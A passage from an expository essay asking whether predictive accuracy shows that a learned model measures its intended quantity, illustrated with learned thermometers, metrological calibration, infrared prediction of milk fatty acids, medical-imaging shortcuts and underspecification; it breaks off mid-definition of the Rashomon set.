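# Does predictive accuracy show that a learned model measures what it is meant to measure?

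## Predicting a label and measuring a quantity

A learned instrument is a machine-learning model whose outputs people use as measurements. A simple example is a thermometer whose scale is learned from data. An engineer puts a box of gas and moisture sensors, with no thermometer among them, on a roof next to a weather station's thermometer and records the output of both for a few months. The sensors' output also shifts with temperature. A computer then searches for a formula that converts the sensor outputs into the station's temperatures, and the engineer tests the formula on weeks of data left out of the search. If the errors are small, the engineer can remove the station thermometer and use the box alone to report temperatures in degrees Celsius.

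Researchers build instruments in much the same way to measure household wealth from satellite images or phone records, the energy of particle jets, brain health from scans, and the quality of a chatbot's answers. They usually accept such an instrument because it predicts well on cases held back from training. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives a reason to require more than accurate prediction, again using thermometers as the example. Two learned thermometers can both pass the standard checks and still disagree by an amount that changes with the temperature. In physical measurement, people treat that pattern as a failure of the instruments, because noise alone would not make the disagreement depend on temperature.

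### The chain from quantity to label

Judging such an instrument requires distinguishing four things. The *target quantity* is the property the instrument is meant to measure, here the air temperature on the roof. The *observation* is the model's input, here the sensor outputs at one moment. The *reading* is the number the model gives for that observation. The *reference label* is the value that another measuring procedure, here the station thermometer, recorded for the same moment. Developers use reference labels both to train the model and to test it.

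The air affects the reading by one route, through the sensors and the model, and the label by another, through the station thermometer. Nobody has the air temperature itself on file. Write $q$ for the quantity, $x$ for the observation, $m(x)$ for the reading and $y$ for the label. Then

$$m(x) - q = [m(x) - y] + [y - q].$$

A user of the instrument cares about the left side. A developer with a table of observations and labels can calculate the first bracket for every row, and held-out error summarises only that difference between reading and label. Calculating the second bracket requires information from outside the table. Suppose the station thermometer sits in a badly ventilated housing and reads 1 °C high on sunny afternoons. A model that reproduces its readings exactly has zero test error but is also 1 °C too high on those afternoons. The brackets can also cancel. A model that reads 1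 °C below the label on sunny afternoons gives the correct temperature, but its test error is higher than that of the model that matches the label.

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher of science Eran Tal (2023) uses the term "label-matching conception of accuracy" for the habit of judging a model only by how well its predictions match the labels. Tal objects that even carefully collected labels are stand-ins for the quantity the model is meant to measure.

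### Training, testing and shift

Most learned instruments come from supervised learning. The developer picks a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a *loss*, a rule for scoring how bad a mismatch between output and label is. A program then adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to reduce the total loss on the labelled examples. Before this starts, the developer sets some labelled cases aside. Comparing outputs with labels on these held-out cases helps detect a formula that has merely memorised its examples.

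For numerical readings the usual score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between reading and label:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(m(x_i) - y_i)^2.$$

Errors of 1, −1 and 2 degrees give a mean squared error (MSE) of 2, or about 1.4 degrees after taking the square root. Because the MSE is an average, different patterns of error can produce the same score. A thermometer that is off by one degree every day has the same MSE as one that is exact on three days out of four and off by two degrees on the fourth.

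The held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to train a model and the cases it is later used on. If the engineer trained the box on data from March to June, using it in November would be a shift, and so would moving it to a city with dirtier air. Held-out days from the spring provide little evidence of how accurate the box would be in either situation.

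None of this requires knowing why the sensors respond as they do. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace this kind of prediction back to Edmund Halley, who in 1693 turned the birth and death records of Breslau into a table of survivors by age and used it to price life annuities. Halley's lesson, as they put it, was that "prediction requires no physics". He needed only for future deaths to follow the pattern of past ones. But he also had an advantage that the roof engineer lacks, because the parish clerks recorded deaths, which were what the seller of an annuity needed to know about. The second bracket was therefore close to zero.

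### What fixes the scale

A *measurement function* is the mapping from observations to readings that a particular trained model implements. A mercury thermometer also has such a mapping, which its maker chose. Mercury expands when it warms, the narrow tube turns a small change in volume into a visible change in length, and the marks on the glass convert length to degrees. The maker can explain why the column rises, and therefore what would make the thermometer fail. For example, mercury freezes near −39 °C.

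The developer of a learned instrument chooses its mapping only indirectly. Žliobaitė lists the training data, the model class, the loss function and the optimisation procedure as the things that determine it. Writing from measurement engineering, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) also note in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* that the practitioner does not directly select the relation between the quantity and the inputs, which adds a component of uncertainty that a conventional instrument does not have. A second training run with the same choices may produce a different mapping with the same test error. Žliobaitė therefore proposes a further requirement, *measurement stability*, under which all the models that one procedure would accept must agree.

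Makers of physical thermometers also need data, since somebody has to find out where the marks go, so their instruments differ from learned models partly in degree. The design of a physical thermometer often leaves only two numbers to set from data, whereas a neural network can have millions of parameters, with many settings that fit the labels equally well. A designed instrument can also draw support from other parts of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an old puzzle about using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, which looks circular. The circle can be avoided by checking the mercury against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not presuppose thermal expansion. The only support for the roof box's readings is their agreement with the station thermometer.

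### How metrologists calibrate

Metrologists, who study measurement, have an older routine for tying an instrument to a quantity. It starts from a distinction between an *indication* and an *outcome*, which *Calibration* (Tal, 2017) sets out. An indication is the final state of the instrument, such as the height of a column or the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, with a unit and a margin of uncertainty, such as that a stone has a mass of 20 grams, give or take one. The digits on a learned thermometer's display are only an indication until someone has justified inferring the air temperature from them, even though they are already in degrees Celsius and look like an outcome.

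Calibration supplies that justification. Tal's example is a caliper, a sliding gauge for measuring widths. In *forward calibration*, a metrologist closes the jaws on gauge blocks, which are metal blocks of accurately known length, and records the caliper's indication, or reading, for each. The metrologist uses these pairs to build a model that gives the expected indication for any length, with further terms for influences such as room temperature, and revises the model, and sometimes the apparatus, until the fit is good enough. In *backward calibration*, someone closes the caliper on an object of unknown width and uses the model to infer the width that best accounts for the indication. If conditions have stayed the same and nothing else needs correcting, the backward function is the inverse of the forward one. The official definition, from the vocabulary maintained by the JCGM, an international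 metrology committee, has the same two steps and attaches uncertainties to both.

An article in the June 2023 issue of Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine describes how to calibrate an alcohol thermometer. If the height of the column is a straight-line function of temperature, two objects at known temperatures are enough. For example, if the column stands at 40 mm at 0 °C and at 100 mm at 50 °C, it rises 1.2 mm per degree, and a height of 70 mm means 25 °C. In practice the same temperature produces slightly different heights on different occasions, so a real calibration yields a strip around the line, and the width of the strip at a given height is the instrument's uncertainty there. The result also holds only under certain conditions, a concern known in machine learning as distribution shift. Phillips, Estler and colleagues treat these conditions and the definition of the quantity as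 central in a technical account of calibration.

Supervised training looks much like calibration, with labels in place of gauge blocks. Tal draws this parallel but says it is limited, because a trained model is a model of the data, while a metrologist's model is a model of the measuring process. The caliper model has a term for temperature because metal expands, but nobody added terms to the neural network for that kind of reason.

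Calibration and supervised learning also usually fit their equations in opposite directions. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes calibration as fitting the instrument's response as a function of known values, then solving the fitted equation for the unknown value that corresponds to a new response. Most supervised models instead fit the label directly as a function of the observation. When the sensors are noisy, the two methods generally give different scales, even from the same data.

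Metrologists also allow for faults in the standard. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, a condition no laboratory can fully meet. More than a dozen caesium clocks around the world, known as primary frequency standards, come close, but their rates differ slightly because laboratory conditions differ. When metrologists calibrate a lesser clock against one of these, they estimate the caesium clock's biases from theory and side experiments and include them in the statement of accuracy. If they scored the lesser clock by how closely it reproduced the caesium clock's rate, it would inherit those biases. A developer who reports only test error has not estimated the biases of the standard.

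Tal goes further and argues that calibration does not strictly need standards, contrary to what the 2017 paper describes as the common view. On this account, the measurement outcome is the range of values that makes the model of the whole measuring process predict best and cohere best with its other parts. If that is right, labels are one of several possible references for calibrating a learned instrument, and a developer with poor labels does not necessarily have to rely on them.

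### The other sense of "calibration"

Machine-learning researchers use the same word for a different property. *Statistical calibration* is agreement, on average, between a model's predicted values or stated confidence and what people then observe. A weather service is statistically calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. The roof thermometer is statistically calibrated if nine in ten of its 90% intervals contain the label or, under another definition, if the labels average 20 °C over all the times it shows 20 °C.

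*Instrument calibration* is the procedure metrologists use. In *Calibration in machine learning*, Mark Levene of NPL, a British measurement laboratory, describes it as comparing a device's values with those of a standard that is generally more accurate. A device can be statistically calibrated and still be useless. For example, a box that always shows the roof's average temperature over the year is statistically calibrated, because the labels average out to its only reading, but it doesn't measure temperature. If the engineer moves the box to a colder town, it is no longer even statistically calibrated, although nothing inside it has changed.

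### Two accounts of validity

Metrologists mostly work on quantities that physicists have already defined. Psychologists seldom have such definitions, and they have argued for decades about what makes a test a measure of "intelligence" or "anxiety". They use the term *validity* for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic answer in 1955. A concept such as anxiety has a network of expected relations to other concepts and to things people can observe, and a test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these relations. Psychologists call checking this construct validation. It includes seeing whether different procedures for measuring the same attribute agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and whether scores respond to experiments as expected. For the box on the roof, the network would include agreement with an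 infrared thermometer, a drop when a cold front arrives, and no change when only the humidity changes. But anything that rises and falls with temperature will pass many of these checks. The method also needs a theory from which to derive the expected relations. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that happiness researchers often work without one and rely on what their respondents believe happiness is, which reduces validation to a technical routine.

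Denny Borsboom, a theorist of psychological testing, sets a stricter requirement. The attribute must exist, and variations in it must "causally produce variations in the outcomes" of the procedure. If the engineer adds the date and hour to the model's inputs, the test error may well fall, because July afternoons are warm. But the date and hour are then *cues*, features of the observation that the model relies on, and the air temperature does not cause them. If a heater warms the air, the part of the reading that depends on the date and hour will not change.

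Borsboom's definition does not require that temperature alone change a thermometer's reading, or that the reading change by the right amount. People can also reasonably doubt that poverty, or the quality of an answer, is a single attribute that could cause a reading to change.

In lecture slides, Stefan Riezler and Michael Hagmann try to apply the definition to trained models by replacing causation with a correlation between features and labels that holds across environments, meaning different splits of the test data. This is a much weaker requirement, since all the splits come from one dataset. Riezler and Hagmann do not think that accurate prediction across test sets is enough either, because the prediction can be circular. For example, doctors compute one common score for liver failure from the level of bilirubin in the blood. The score is 0 up to a level of 1.2, rises in fixed steps,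 and is 4 above 11.9. A model with bilirubin among its inputs and the score as its label will recover those steps and predict almost perfectly on every split. But it has learned the definition of the score, and it is of no use where bilirubin is missing from the records.

A learned instrument therefore measures its target if the model reproduces the label everywhere people will use it and the label captures the quantity. Held-out error is direct evidence for the first condition, but only in cases like the held-out ones. The station thermometer is gone by the roof box's first winter, so nobody is computing the error under those conditions. More held-out days would not help test the second condition, because every new label would come from the same badly ventilated housing.

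## How the training data decide which signal the model reads

The signal that the roof box's formula uses determines whether the box still works in its first winter. Suppose the air on the roof became drier as it warmed between March and June. A formula that relies heavily on the moisture sensor could then match the station thermometer all spring, but it would read far too high on a cold, dry day in January. Training can produce such a formula because the program gives weight to whatever varied with the labels in the training sample, and this formula keeps the loss low.

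Dairy chemists have worked on this kind of problem for years. To measure how much of each fatty acid a cow's milk contains, they often use a model that responds mostly to the milk's total fat content.

### Fatty acids from an infrared spectrum

Milk fat contains more than 400 fatty acids, but only about 15 each make up 1% or more of it. Chemists name a fatty acid by the length of its carbon chain and its number of double bonds. C14:0 has 14 carbons and no double bonds, and C18:1 has 18 carbons and one double bond. Gas chromatography is the trusted method for measuring them. A technician converts the fatty acids into a form that evaporates easily, and a long heated column separates them so that a detector can measure each in turn. This is accurate but slow and expensive. An infrared instrument can process up to 500 samples an hour, as Soyeurt, Dardenne and colleagues (2006) note in *Estimating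 Fatty Acid Content in Cow Milk Using Mid-Infrared Spectrometry*. Developers therefore use the chromatograph to label a modest number of samples and train a model to predict those labels from infrared spectra.

A spectrum records how strongly the milk absorbs infrared light at several hundred frequencies. Each kind of chemical bond absorbs at its own frequencies, so it is fairly easy to tell fat from protein or lactose. Fatty acids are much harder to tell apart because they all consist of the same few kinds of bond. *Fatty Acid Prediction in Bovine Milk by Attenuated Total Reflection Infrared Spectroscopy* (Akhgar, Nürnberger and colleagues, 2021) lists three absorption bands from double bonds that would help. None of them shows up in the usual spectrum of whole milk, partly because water and the instrument's windows block the light at those frequencies.

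Chemists usually turn spectra into concentrations with *partial least squares* (PLS), a form of linear regression for inputs that rise and fall together. Put the spectra in a table $X$, with a row for each sample and a column for each frequency, and the labels for one fatty acid in a column $y$, and subtract the average from every column. PLS first weights each frequency by its covariance with the label, which is a measure of how much the two vary together:

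$$w = \frac{X^{\top}y}{\lVert X^{\top}y\rVert}.$$

It then adds up each sample's weighted absorptions to get a score, $t = Xw$, and fits a straight line that predicts the label from that score. It subtracts from $X$ the part that $t$ accounts for and repeats these steps on the remainder to get a second component, then a third. The developer stops adding components when another one no longer helps, for example in predicting samples left out of the fit. The components combine into a single weight for each frequency, so the reading is still a weighted sum of absorptions.

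The training data affect the model at the first step. Fattier milk generally contains more C14:0 and more C16:0, so the formulas for both give large weights to the frequencies at which all fat absorbs. Later components could in principle pick out what distinguishes each fatty acid. But each subtraction removes signal and leaves the noise, as Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues (2021) explain in *Cage of covariance in calibration modeling*, so the later components are less certain. A model with too few components will partly measure one substance through the signals of others.

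### Per decilitre of milk or per gram of fat

Soyeurt and colleagues collected 600 milk samples from 275 cows of six breeds, chose 49 with varied spectra, and measured their fatty acids by chromatography. They fitted two PLS formulas for each fatty acid, one to predict grams per decilitre of milk and one to predict grams per 100 grams of fat. They scored the formulas on left-out samples with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The score for C16:0 was 0.82 per decilitre of milk and 0.50 per 100 grams of fat, and the corresponding scores for C18:0 were 0.69 and 0.09.

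Both numbers come from the same spectra and the same chromatograph. They differ because dividing by total fat removes the part of the variation that was easy to predict. The amount of a fatty acid in milk is the total fat multiplied by that fatty acid's share of the fat, and the fat content of the collected samples ranged from about 3 to nearly 8 grams per decilitre. Suppose total fat varies by 25% around its average from cow to cow, and the share independently varies by 10%. A formula that recovers total fat perfectly and multiplies it by the average share then has an $R^2$ of about 0.85 for the amount but zero for the share, because it gives every cow the same share.

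Soyeurt and colleagues argued that their formulas did not measure only total fat. If total fat were the only cue, the readings could not correlate with a fatty acid more strongly than total fat itself does. In their samples, total fat correlated with C14:0 at only 0.36, while the readings correlated with it at 0.90. This rules out total fat as the sole cue in those 49 samples. It doesn't show that the formula responds to C14:0 in particular, because any other spectral feature that varied with C14:0 across those herds would have helped the prediction just as much.

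A more direct test is to change the correlation. Eskildsen, Skov and colleagues (2016) did this for milk proteins in *Quantification of bovine milk protein composition and coagulation properties using infrared spectroscopy*, using samples from 426 Holstein and 406 Jersey cows in Danish herds. Some individual proteins seemed predictable from the spectrum, with $R^2$ between 0.66 and 0.71, but the predictions relied on the proteins' correlation with total protein. For β-casein, they trained the model on one breed and tested it on the other. The relation between β-casein and total protein differed between the breeds, and the predictions for the second breed were wrong. Season may have contributed to the difference, because the Holstein samples came from autumn and the Jersey samples from late winter and spring. A seasonal effect would still be a problem for the model, since dairies test milk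 all year.

Akhgar and colleagues describe two similar tests on fatty acids from a 2014 study by Eskildsen's group. In the first, formulas trained on one breed gave biased readings for another. This shows that a particular trained formula depends on a correlation. In the second, the researchers took skimmed milk, which has almost no fat, and added three of the most abundant fatty acids in amounts chosen so that they did not rise and fall together. PLS models trained on these mixtures performed significantly worse than models trained on ordinary whole milk, which shows how little any formula can learn from the spectrum without such a correlation. Some of the loss, however, could be because added fat may mix into milk differently from natural fat.

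Akhgar and colleagues then physically removed the main cue. They centrifuged milk from 45 cows, skimmed off the pure fat and took its spectrum with a technique that also shows the missing double-bond bands. Because each sample is all fat, total fat cannot vary and so cannot help the model predict. The table compares their cross-validated $R^2$ values with those of Soyeurt and colleagues.

| Fatty acid | Whole milk, per dL of milk (Soyeurt and colleagues) | Whole milk, per 100 g of fat (Soyeurt and colleagues) | Separated fat, per 100 g of fat (Akhgar and colleagues) |
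|---|---|---|---|
| C6:0 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| C14:0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| C16:0 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| C18:0 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| C18:1 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

The two studies used different cows and laboratories, and Akhgar and colleagues selected the frequencies for each formula using all 45 samples, which probably raised their scores a little. Even so, the change for C18:0 is very large. Predictions of C6:0 did not improve, and its share of the fat was still highly correlated with that of C8:0.

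### The cage of covariance

A model that predicts one fatty acid from total fat gives biased results when the correlation between the two changes. A set of models that predict several fatty acids from the same few signals has a further defect, which Eskildsen and colleagues named the *cage of covariance*.

Suppose formulas for twelve fatty acids all draw on the same three PLS components. For any sample of milk the spectrum then supplies three scores, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, and the reading for fatty acid $j$ is

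$$\hat{y}_j = q_{j1}t_1 + q_{j2}t_2 + q_{j3}t_3,$$

where training has fixed the numbers $q$ and all quantities are differences from the training average. Twelve readings come from three numbers, so someone who knows three suitably chosen readings can calculate the other nine. The real fatty acids are under no such restriction. A new feed might raise C14:0 and lower C6:0, but if no combination of the three scores corresponds to that change, no future spectrum will produce it in the readings. In matrix terms, $\hat{Y} = TQ$, and the rank of $\hat{Y}$, the number of its columns that can vary independently, cannot exceed the number of components in $T$. Collecting more milk from the same herds does not raise this limit.

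Two fatty acids, A and B, and one component, total fat, are enough to show the limit. In the invented data below, all in grams per 100 grams of milk, the best-fitting lines are A = 0.10 × fat and B = 0.025 × fat.

| Total fat | A, true | A, reading | B, true | B, reading | A/B, true | A/B, from readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
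| 5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Each formula has an $R^2$ of 0.97, which most users would consider excellent. The true amounts of A and B have a correlation of 0.94, but the instrument's readings of them have a correlation of exactly 1. If a new cow's milk has 5 grams of fat, 0.60 of A and 0.10 of B, the true ratio of A to B is 6, but the instrument gives 0.50 and 0.125, which is again a ratio of 4.

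These formulas even meet Borsboom's causal requirement. If someone stirs 0.1 grams of pure A into the milk, total fat rises by about 0.1 and the reading for A goes up, but only by 0.01, a tenth of the correct amount. The reading for B goes up too.

Real formulas for different fatty acids do not share exactly the same components, so the constraint on their predictions is looser in practice. Eskildsen and colleagues looked for its effect in 890 milk samples from Holstein and Jersey cows, with twelve fatty acids measured by chromatography. They kept only fatty acids with an $R^2$ of at least 0.6, and allowed the models more components than they might need, to rule out overly simple formulas as an explanation. The predicted values were still more strongly correlated with one another than the chromatography values were. They found the same pattern in 663 samples of salmon and 100 pig carcasses.

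In a comparison analysis of total fat, protein and lactose in the same milk, the readings were no more correlated with one another than the reference values were. This shows that PLS does not itself add correlation when the spectrum carries a separate signal for each quantity. The test was an easy one, though, because the reference values for these three came from the infrared instrument's own commercial formulas, with some random noise added.

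Eskildsen and colleagues imagined a breeding programme to select cows with a high ratio of C14:0 to C6:0. Infrared models appeared to predict both fatty acids well. But when they picked three samples with a high ratio according to the chromatograph, none stood out in the infrared readings, and one appeared to have a below-average ratio. A breeder relying on those readings would have passed over these cows. Fitting all the fatty acids jointly, with a version of PLS designed for several labels, did not help.

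How much a model relies on correlations between molecules depends on the instrument and the molecules as well as the data. In *Raman and near Infrared Spectroscopy for Quantification of Fatty Acids* (2022), Afseth, Dankel and colleagues studied 618 salmon with Raman spectroscopy, which measures scattered laser light and separates fats more sharply than near-infrared absorption. Two omega-3 fatty acids, EPA and DHA, had a moderate correlation of 0.51 in the fish. The fitted weights for the two differed in the same small ways as the spectra of the pure substances, including a one-unit shift in the position of one peak, so those models did use some information specific to each fatty acid. For three other fatty acids, with correlations of up to 0.95, the weights were nearly identical. One of the three was present only at a low concentration, and the accuracy of its predictions is hard to explain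 except by its correlation with the other two.

### When an indirect cue is good enough

Suppose that in the training data the target quantity $q$ and the cue $c$ follow $q = \beta c + u$, where $u$ is the part of $q$ unrelated to the cue. A model that uses only the cue gives the reading $\beta c$. If the relation where people use the instrument is $q = \beta' c + u'$, the reading falls short of the truth by

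$$q - \beta c = (\beta' - \beta)\,c + u'.$$

If $\beta'$ equals $\beta$ and $u'$ is as small as it was in training, the indirect cue does not reduce the accuracy of single readings. A dairy can roughly estimate the C14:0 in a tanker of milk from total fat with little loss of accuracy if the milk comes from the same breeds on the same feed as in the training sample. A broad training sample can also help. In the Netherlands, one set of infrared formulas predicted most fatty acids in milk from four breeds with only a minor loss of accuracy.

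In many other uses, $\beta$ will change. The correlations among fatty acids vary with breed, age, feed and season, according to *Visualizing indirect correlations when predicting fatty acid composition* (Eskildsen, Næs and colleagues, 2019). In the invented example above, a breed in which A makes up 12% of the fat instead of 10% would get readings that are too low by a sixth, on average. Breeding is a particularly difficult use, because a programme that selects for an unusual fat composition is trying to change $\beta$, and the readings become less accurate as it succeeds.

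*Genetic variants associated with two major bovine milk fatty acids* (2022) describes a model trained on 883 milk samples and applied to more than 4.6 million spectra from 640,304 cows to find genes that affect C16:0 and C18:1. The researchers used each fatty acid's share of total fat as the label, to keep its correlation with total fat as low as possible. This deals with total fat as a cue, but the shares are still correlated with each other, because they must add up to 100% and a rise in one means a fall in others. In the salmon study, the weights for C16:0 were almost a mirror image of those for one form of C18:1. If the same happened in milk, a gene that appeared to affect C16:0 might really affect C18:1.

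### Scanners, hospitals and tumours

Machine-learning researchers usually call reliance on indirect cues *shortcut learning*. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, defines it as a model's reliance on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation, where the model fails if the cue is removed or reversed or the model is used elsewhere. In medical images the cue often comes from the equipment. Hospitals differ in both their scanners and their patients, so a model can use the look of a scanner's images to predict how ill a patient is.

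*Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays. The researchers selected the training cases so that the type of disease always went together with the way the X-ray was taken, without altering any images or diagnoses. The model trained normally and reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same link. On test images without it, accuracy fell to about 40%. PadChest as a whole does not contain this perfect link, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about hospital practice. But the experiment does show that selecting cases is enough to determine what a model responds to.

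*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, describes a case closer to the milk problem, because the correlations were already in the data. Many groups have trained models to predict a tumour's genetic features from pictures of its tissue, which would be cheaper than a molecular test. Those features tend to occur together, and the study found, across several types of cancer, that the models could not isolate any one of them. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, and CLP Magazine reports that models used that association to predict the mutation. When the researchers looked only at tumours with the instability, accuracy fell substantially. This check works like dividing by total fat, because every tumour in the group has the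 instability and the model can no longer use it to tell them apart.

A model can encode information about the scanner without relying on it for its readings. The 2026 review describes an experiment on a model for tissue slides whose internal features identified the source hospital with a score of 0.948, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A mathematical adjustment to the features cut that score to 0.579 but lowered the score for recognising disease only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model did not need the hospital information much for this task. The review therefore recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content fixed, and checking whether the predictions change.

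One easy way to intervene is to cover part of the image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) masked different regions and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, which could still classify images without the relevant anatomy. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures gave no sign of a shortcut. The paper warns that shortcuts can remain hidden, because a model may use the correct region of the image but the wrong feature within it. Masking has the same weakness in milk, where total fat and C14:0 absorb at the same frequencies, so the chemists could not mask one without the other and had to change the milk itself.

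### Why a random split shares the cue

Developers usually choose the held-out cases by shuffling, so these cases have the same mix of breeds, seasons or scanners as the training cases, apart from chance differences. As a result, $\beta' - \beta$ in the error formula above is close to zero, and the held-out error reflects only $u$, the part of the quantity that the cue misses. A larger test set estimates that error more precisely but does not bring $\beta'$ closer to its value on another farm.

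Cross-validation repeats the shuffle several times, so it has the same limitation. Between a formula based on total fat and one based on a faint signal specific to C14:0, it will select the total-fat formula whenever that formula has the smaller error in the herds at hand, and for those herds the choice is correct.

Developers can instead test a model on an entire breed or hospital held out of training. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (2026) cites a survey of 44 studies that used deep learning on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. Only 7 reported testing on outside data, and 35 did not control for confounders such as age or scanner. Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal an indirect cue. Eskildsen and colleagues detected the β-casein model's indirect cue because Holstein and Jersey milk differ in how β-casein relates to total protein.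 If the relation had been the same in both breeds, the model would have passed the test.

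## How model class, inputs and random seed choose among equally accurate models

The milk formulas relied on total fat because this lowered their error in the sampled herds, and a chemist who repeated the fit on the same samples would have got the same formula. In many other problems, a large number of formulas have the same low error. Which one a developer gets then depends on the type of model, the choice of inputs, and even the random numbers that start the training run.

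### Two cues that never separate

Suppose the roof box has two sensors and that, after scaling, their outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the station's temperature on every day of the spring. Any formula of the form

$$m(x) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

then has zero error, both on the training days and on held-out spring days. On a cold day in winter, $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 10. The box shows 2 °C if $w$ is 1, 6 °C if $w$ is 0.5, and 10 °C if $w$ is 0. The spring data do not even keep $w$ between 0 and 1, and a $w$ of 3 gives −14 °C. The readings from two weightings $w$ and $w'$ differ by $(w-w')(x_1-x_2)$, which is zero for as long as the sensors agree.

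The engineer may settle $w$ without noticing. Leaving $x_2$ out of the inputs makes $w$ equal to 1. A decision tree, which sorts cases by one input at a time, can use either sensor at each step, and some software breaks ties by column order. A linear model can mix the two sensors in any proportion. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, a form of *regularisation*. A penalty on the squared weights, $w^2 + (1-w)^2$, is smallest when $w$ is 0.5. A penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for every $w$ from 0 to 1, so it doesn't determine $w$. With the squared penalty, $w$ also depends on the units. If the engineer records $x_2$ in tenths of a degree, its values are ten times larger and need only a tenth of the weight, and the penalty is then smallest when 99% of the reading comes from that sensor.

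Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting values used in training. Suppose the formula is $a x_1 + b x_2$ and the program adjusts $a$ and $b$ in small steps from random starting values. Because the two inputs are equal on every training day, each step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. The steps bring $a+b$ to 1 but leave $a-b$ at its starting value. If training starts at $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.1$, it ends at $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, and the formula gives 4.4 °C on the winter day. With the starting values swapped, it gives 7.6 °C. The *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices, determines the starting values and therefore the weight each sensor gets.

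Real cues seldom agree perfectly, so one weighting usually fits the data best, though sometimes by very little. If $w^*$ is the best weighting, using $w$ instead adds $(w-w^*)^2$ times the mean squared difference between the sensors to the mean squared error (MSE). With a typical difference of 0.1 degrees in spring, relying entirely on the wrong sensor adds 0.01. If other sources of error already give an MSE of 1, a few months of test days are too few to distinguish 1.01 from 1.

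The same thing can happen when the model class is exactly right. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic and then fitted the equations that had generated it. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, a $\beta$ of 0.5 with 5 infectious days and a $\beta$ of 0.4 with 10 both give growth of 0.3 per day. Two fits matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the value of $D$ at which the fitting started determined which peak was predicted.

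### What low error does guarantee

Low test error does limit how far two models can disagree on cases like the test cases. Call the models $f$ and $g$ and the label $y$. In every case $f - g = (f-y) - (g-y)$. Squaring both sides and averaging over the test distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \text{MSE}_f + \text{MSE}_g - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-y)(g-y)].$$

The right side is largest when the two models' errors are in opposite directions and in proportion to each other. It follows that

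$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{MSE}_f} + \sqrt{\text{MSE}_g}.$$

If two thermometers each have a root-mean-square error of 2 degrees, their root-mean-square disagreement is at most 4 degrees. It reaches 4 only if, on every reading, one is too high by as much as the other is too low. If their errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the last term of the equation vanishes and the disagreement is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 degrees. In practice, two models often disagree less than this, partly because a faulty label adds the same error to both.

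The equation has another form, which Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use to show how developers can reduce disagreement:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = 2\,(\text{MSE}_f + \text{MSE}_g - 2\,\text{MSE}_{\text{avg}}),$$

where $\text{MSE}_{\text{avg}}$ is the error of the average of the two models. Two models can disagree a lot only if averaging them would make a much better model. Now suppose two teams work separately, and each trains $k$ models and combines them by linear regression. The expected mean squared disagreement between the teams is at most four times the fall in MSE that a team could expect from using $2k$ models instead of $k$. If doubling would lower the MSE by 0.05, the teams' thermometers typically differ by no more than about 0.45 degrees. Neither team has to be accurate for this to hold. If almost none of the models they train contain the useful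 signal, the teams will agree on poor predictions.

These limits apply to averages, and a single case can be much worse. With 400 test days and a root-mean-square error of 2 degrees, the squared errors add up to 1,600, and a flexible enough model could have all of that error on one day. One thermometer could then be 40 degrees too high on that day and another 40 degrees too low. This example is contrived, but the test score does not rule it out. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this result for forecasts.

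The limits also apply only to the distribution that the test cases came from. In the two-sensor example, both models have zero error in spring, so they must agree perfectly then, but the calculation gives no limit on their disagreement in winter.

### Underspecification and the Rashomon set

*Underspecification* occurs when a training and testing procedure accepts many models that behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training population has to use an unreliable cue. Retraining does not fix a structural failure, because every accurate model has the same defect. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the defect may be just as accurate, but the procedure has no way to select it.

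Researchers call the collection of near-equally accurate models the *Rashomon set*. If $L(f)$ is a model's loss, $L^*$ the lowest loss in the class $\mathcal{F}$, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance, the set is

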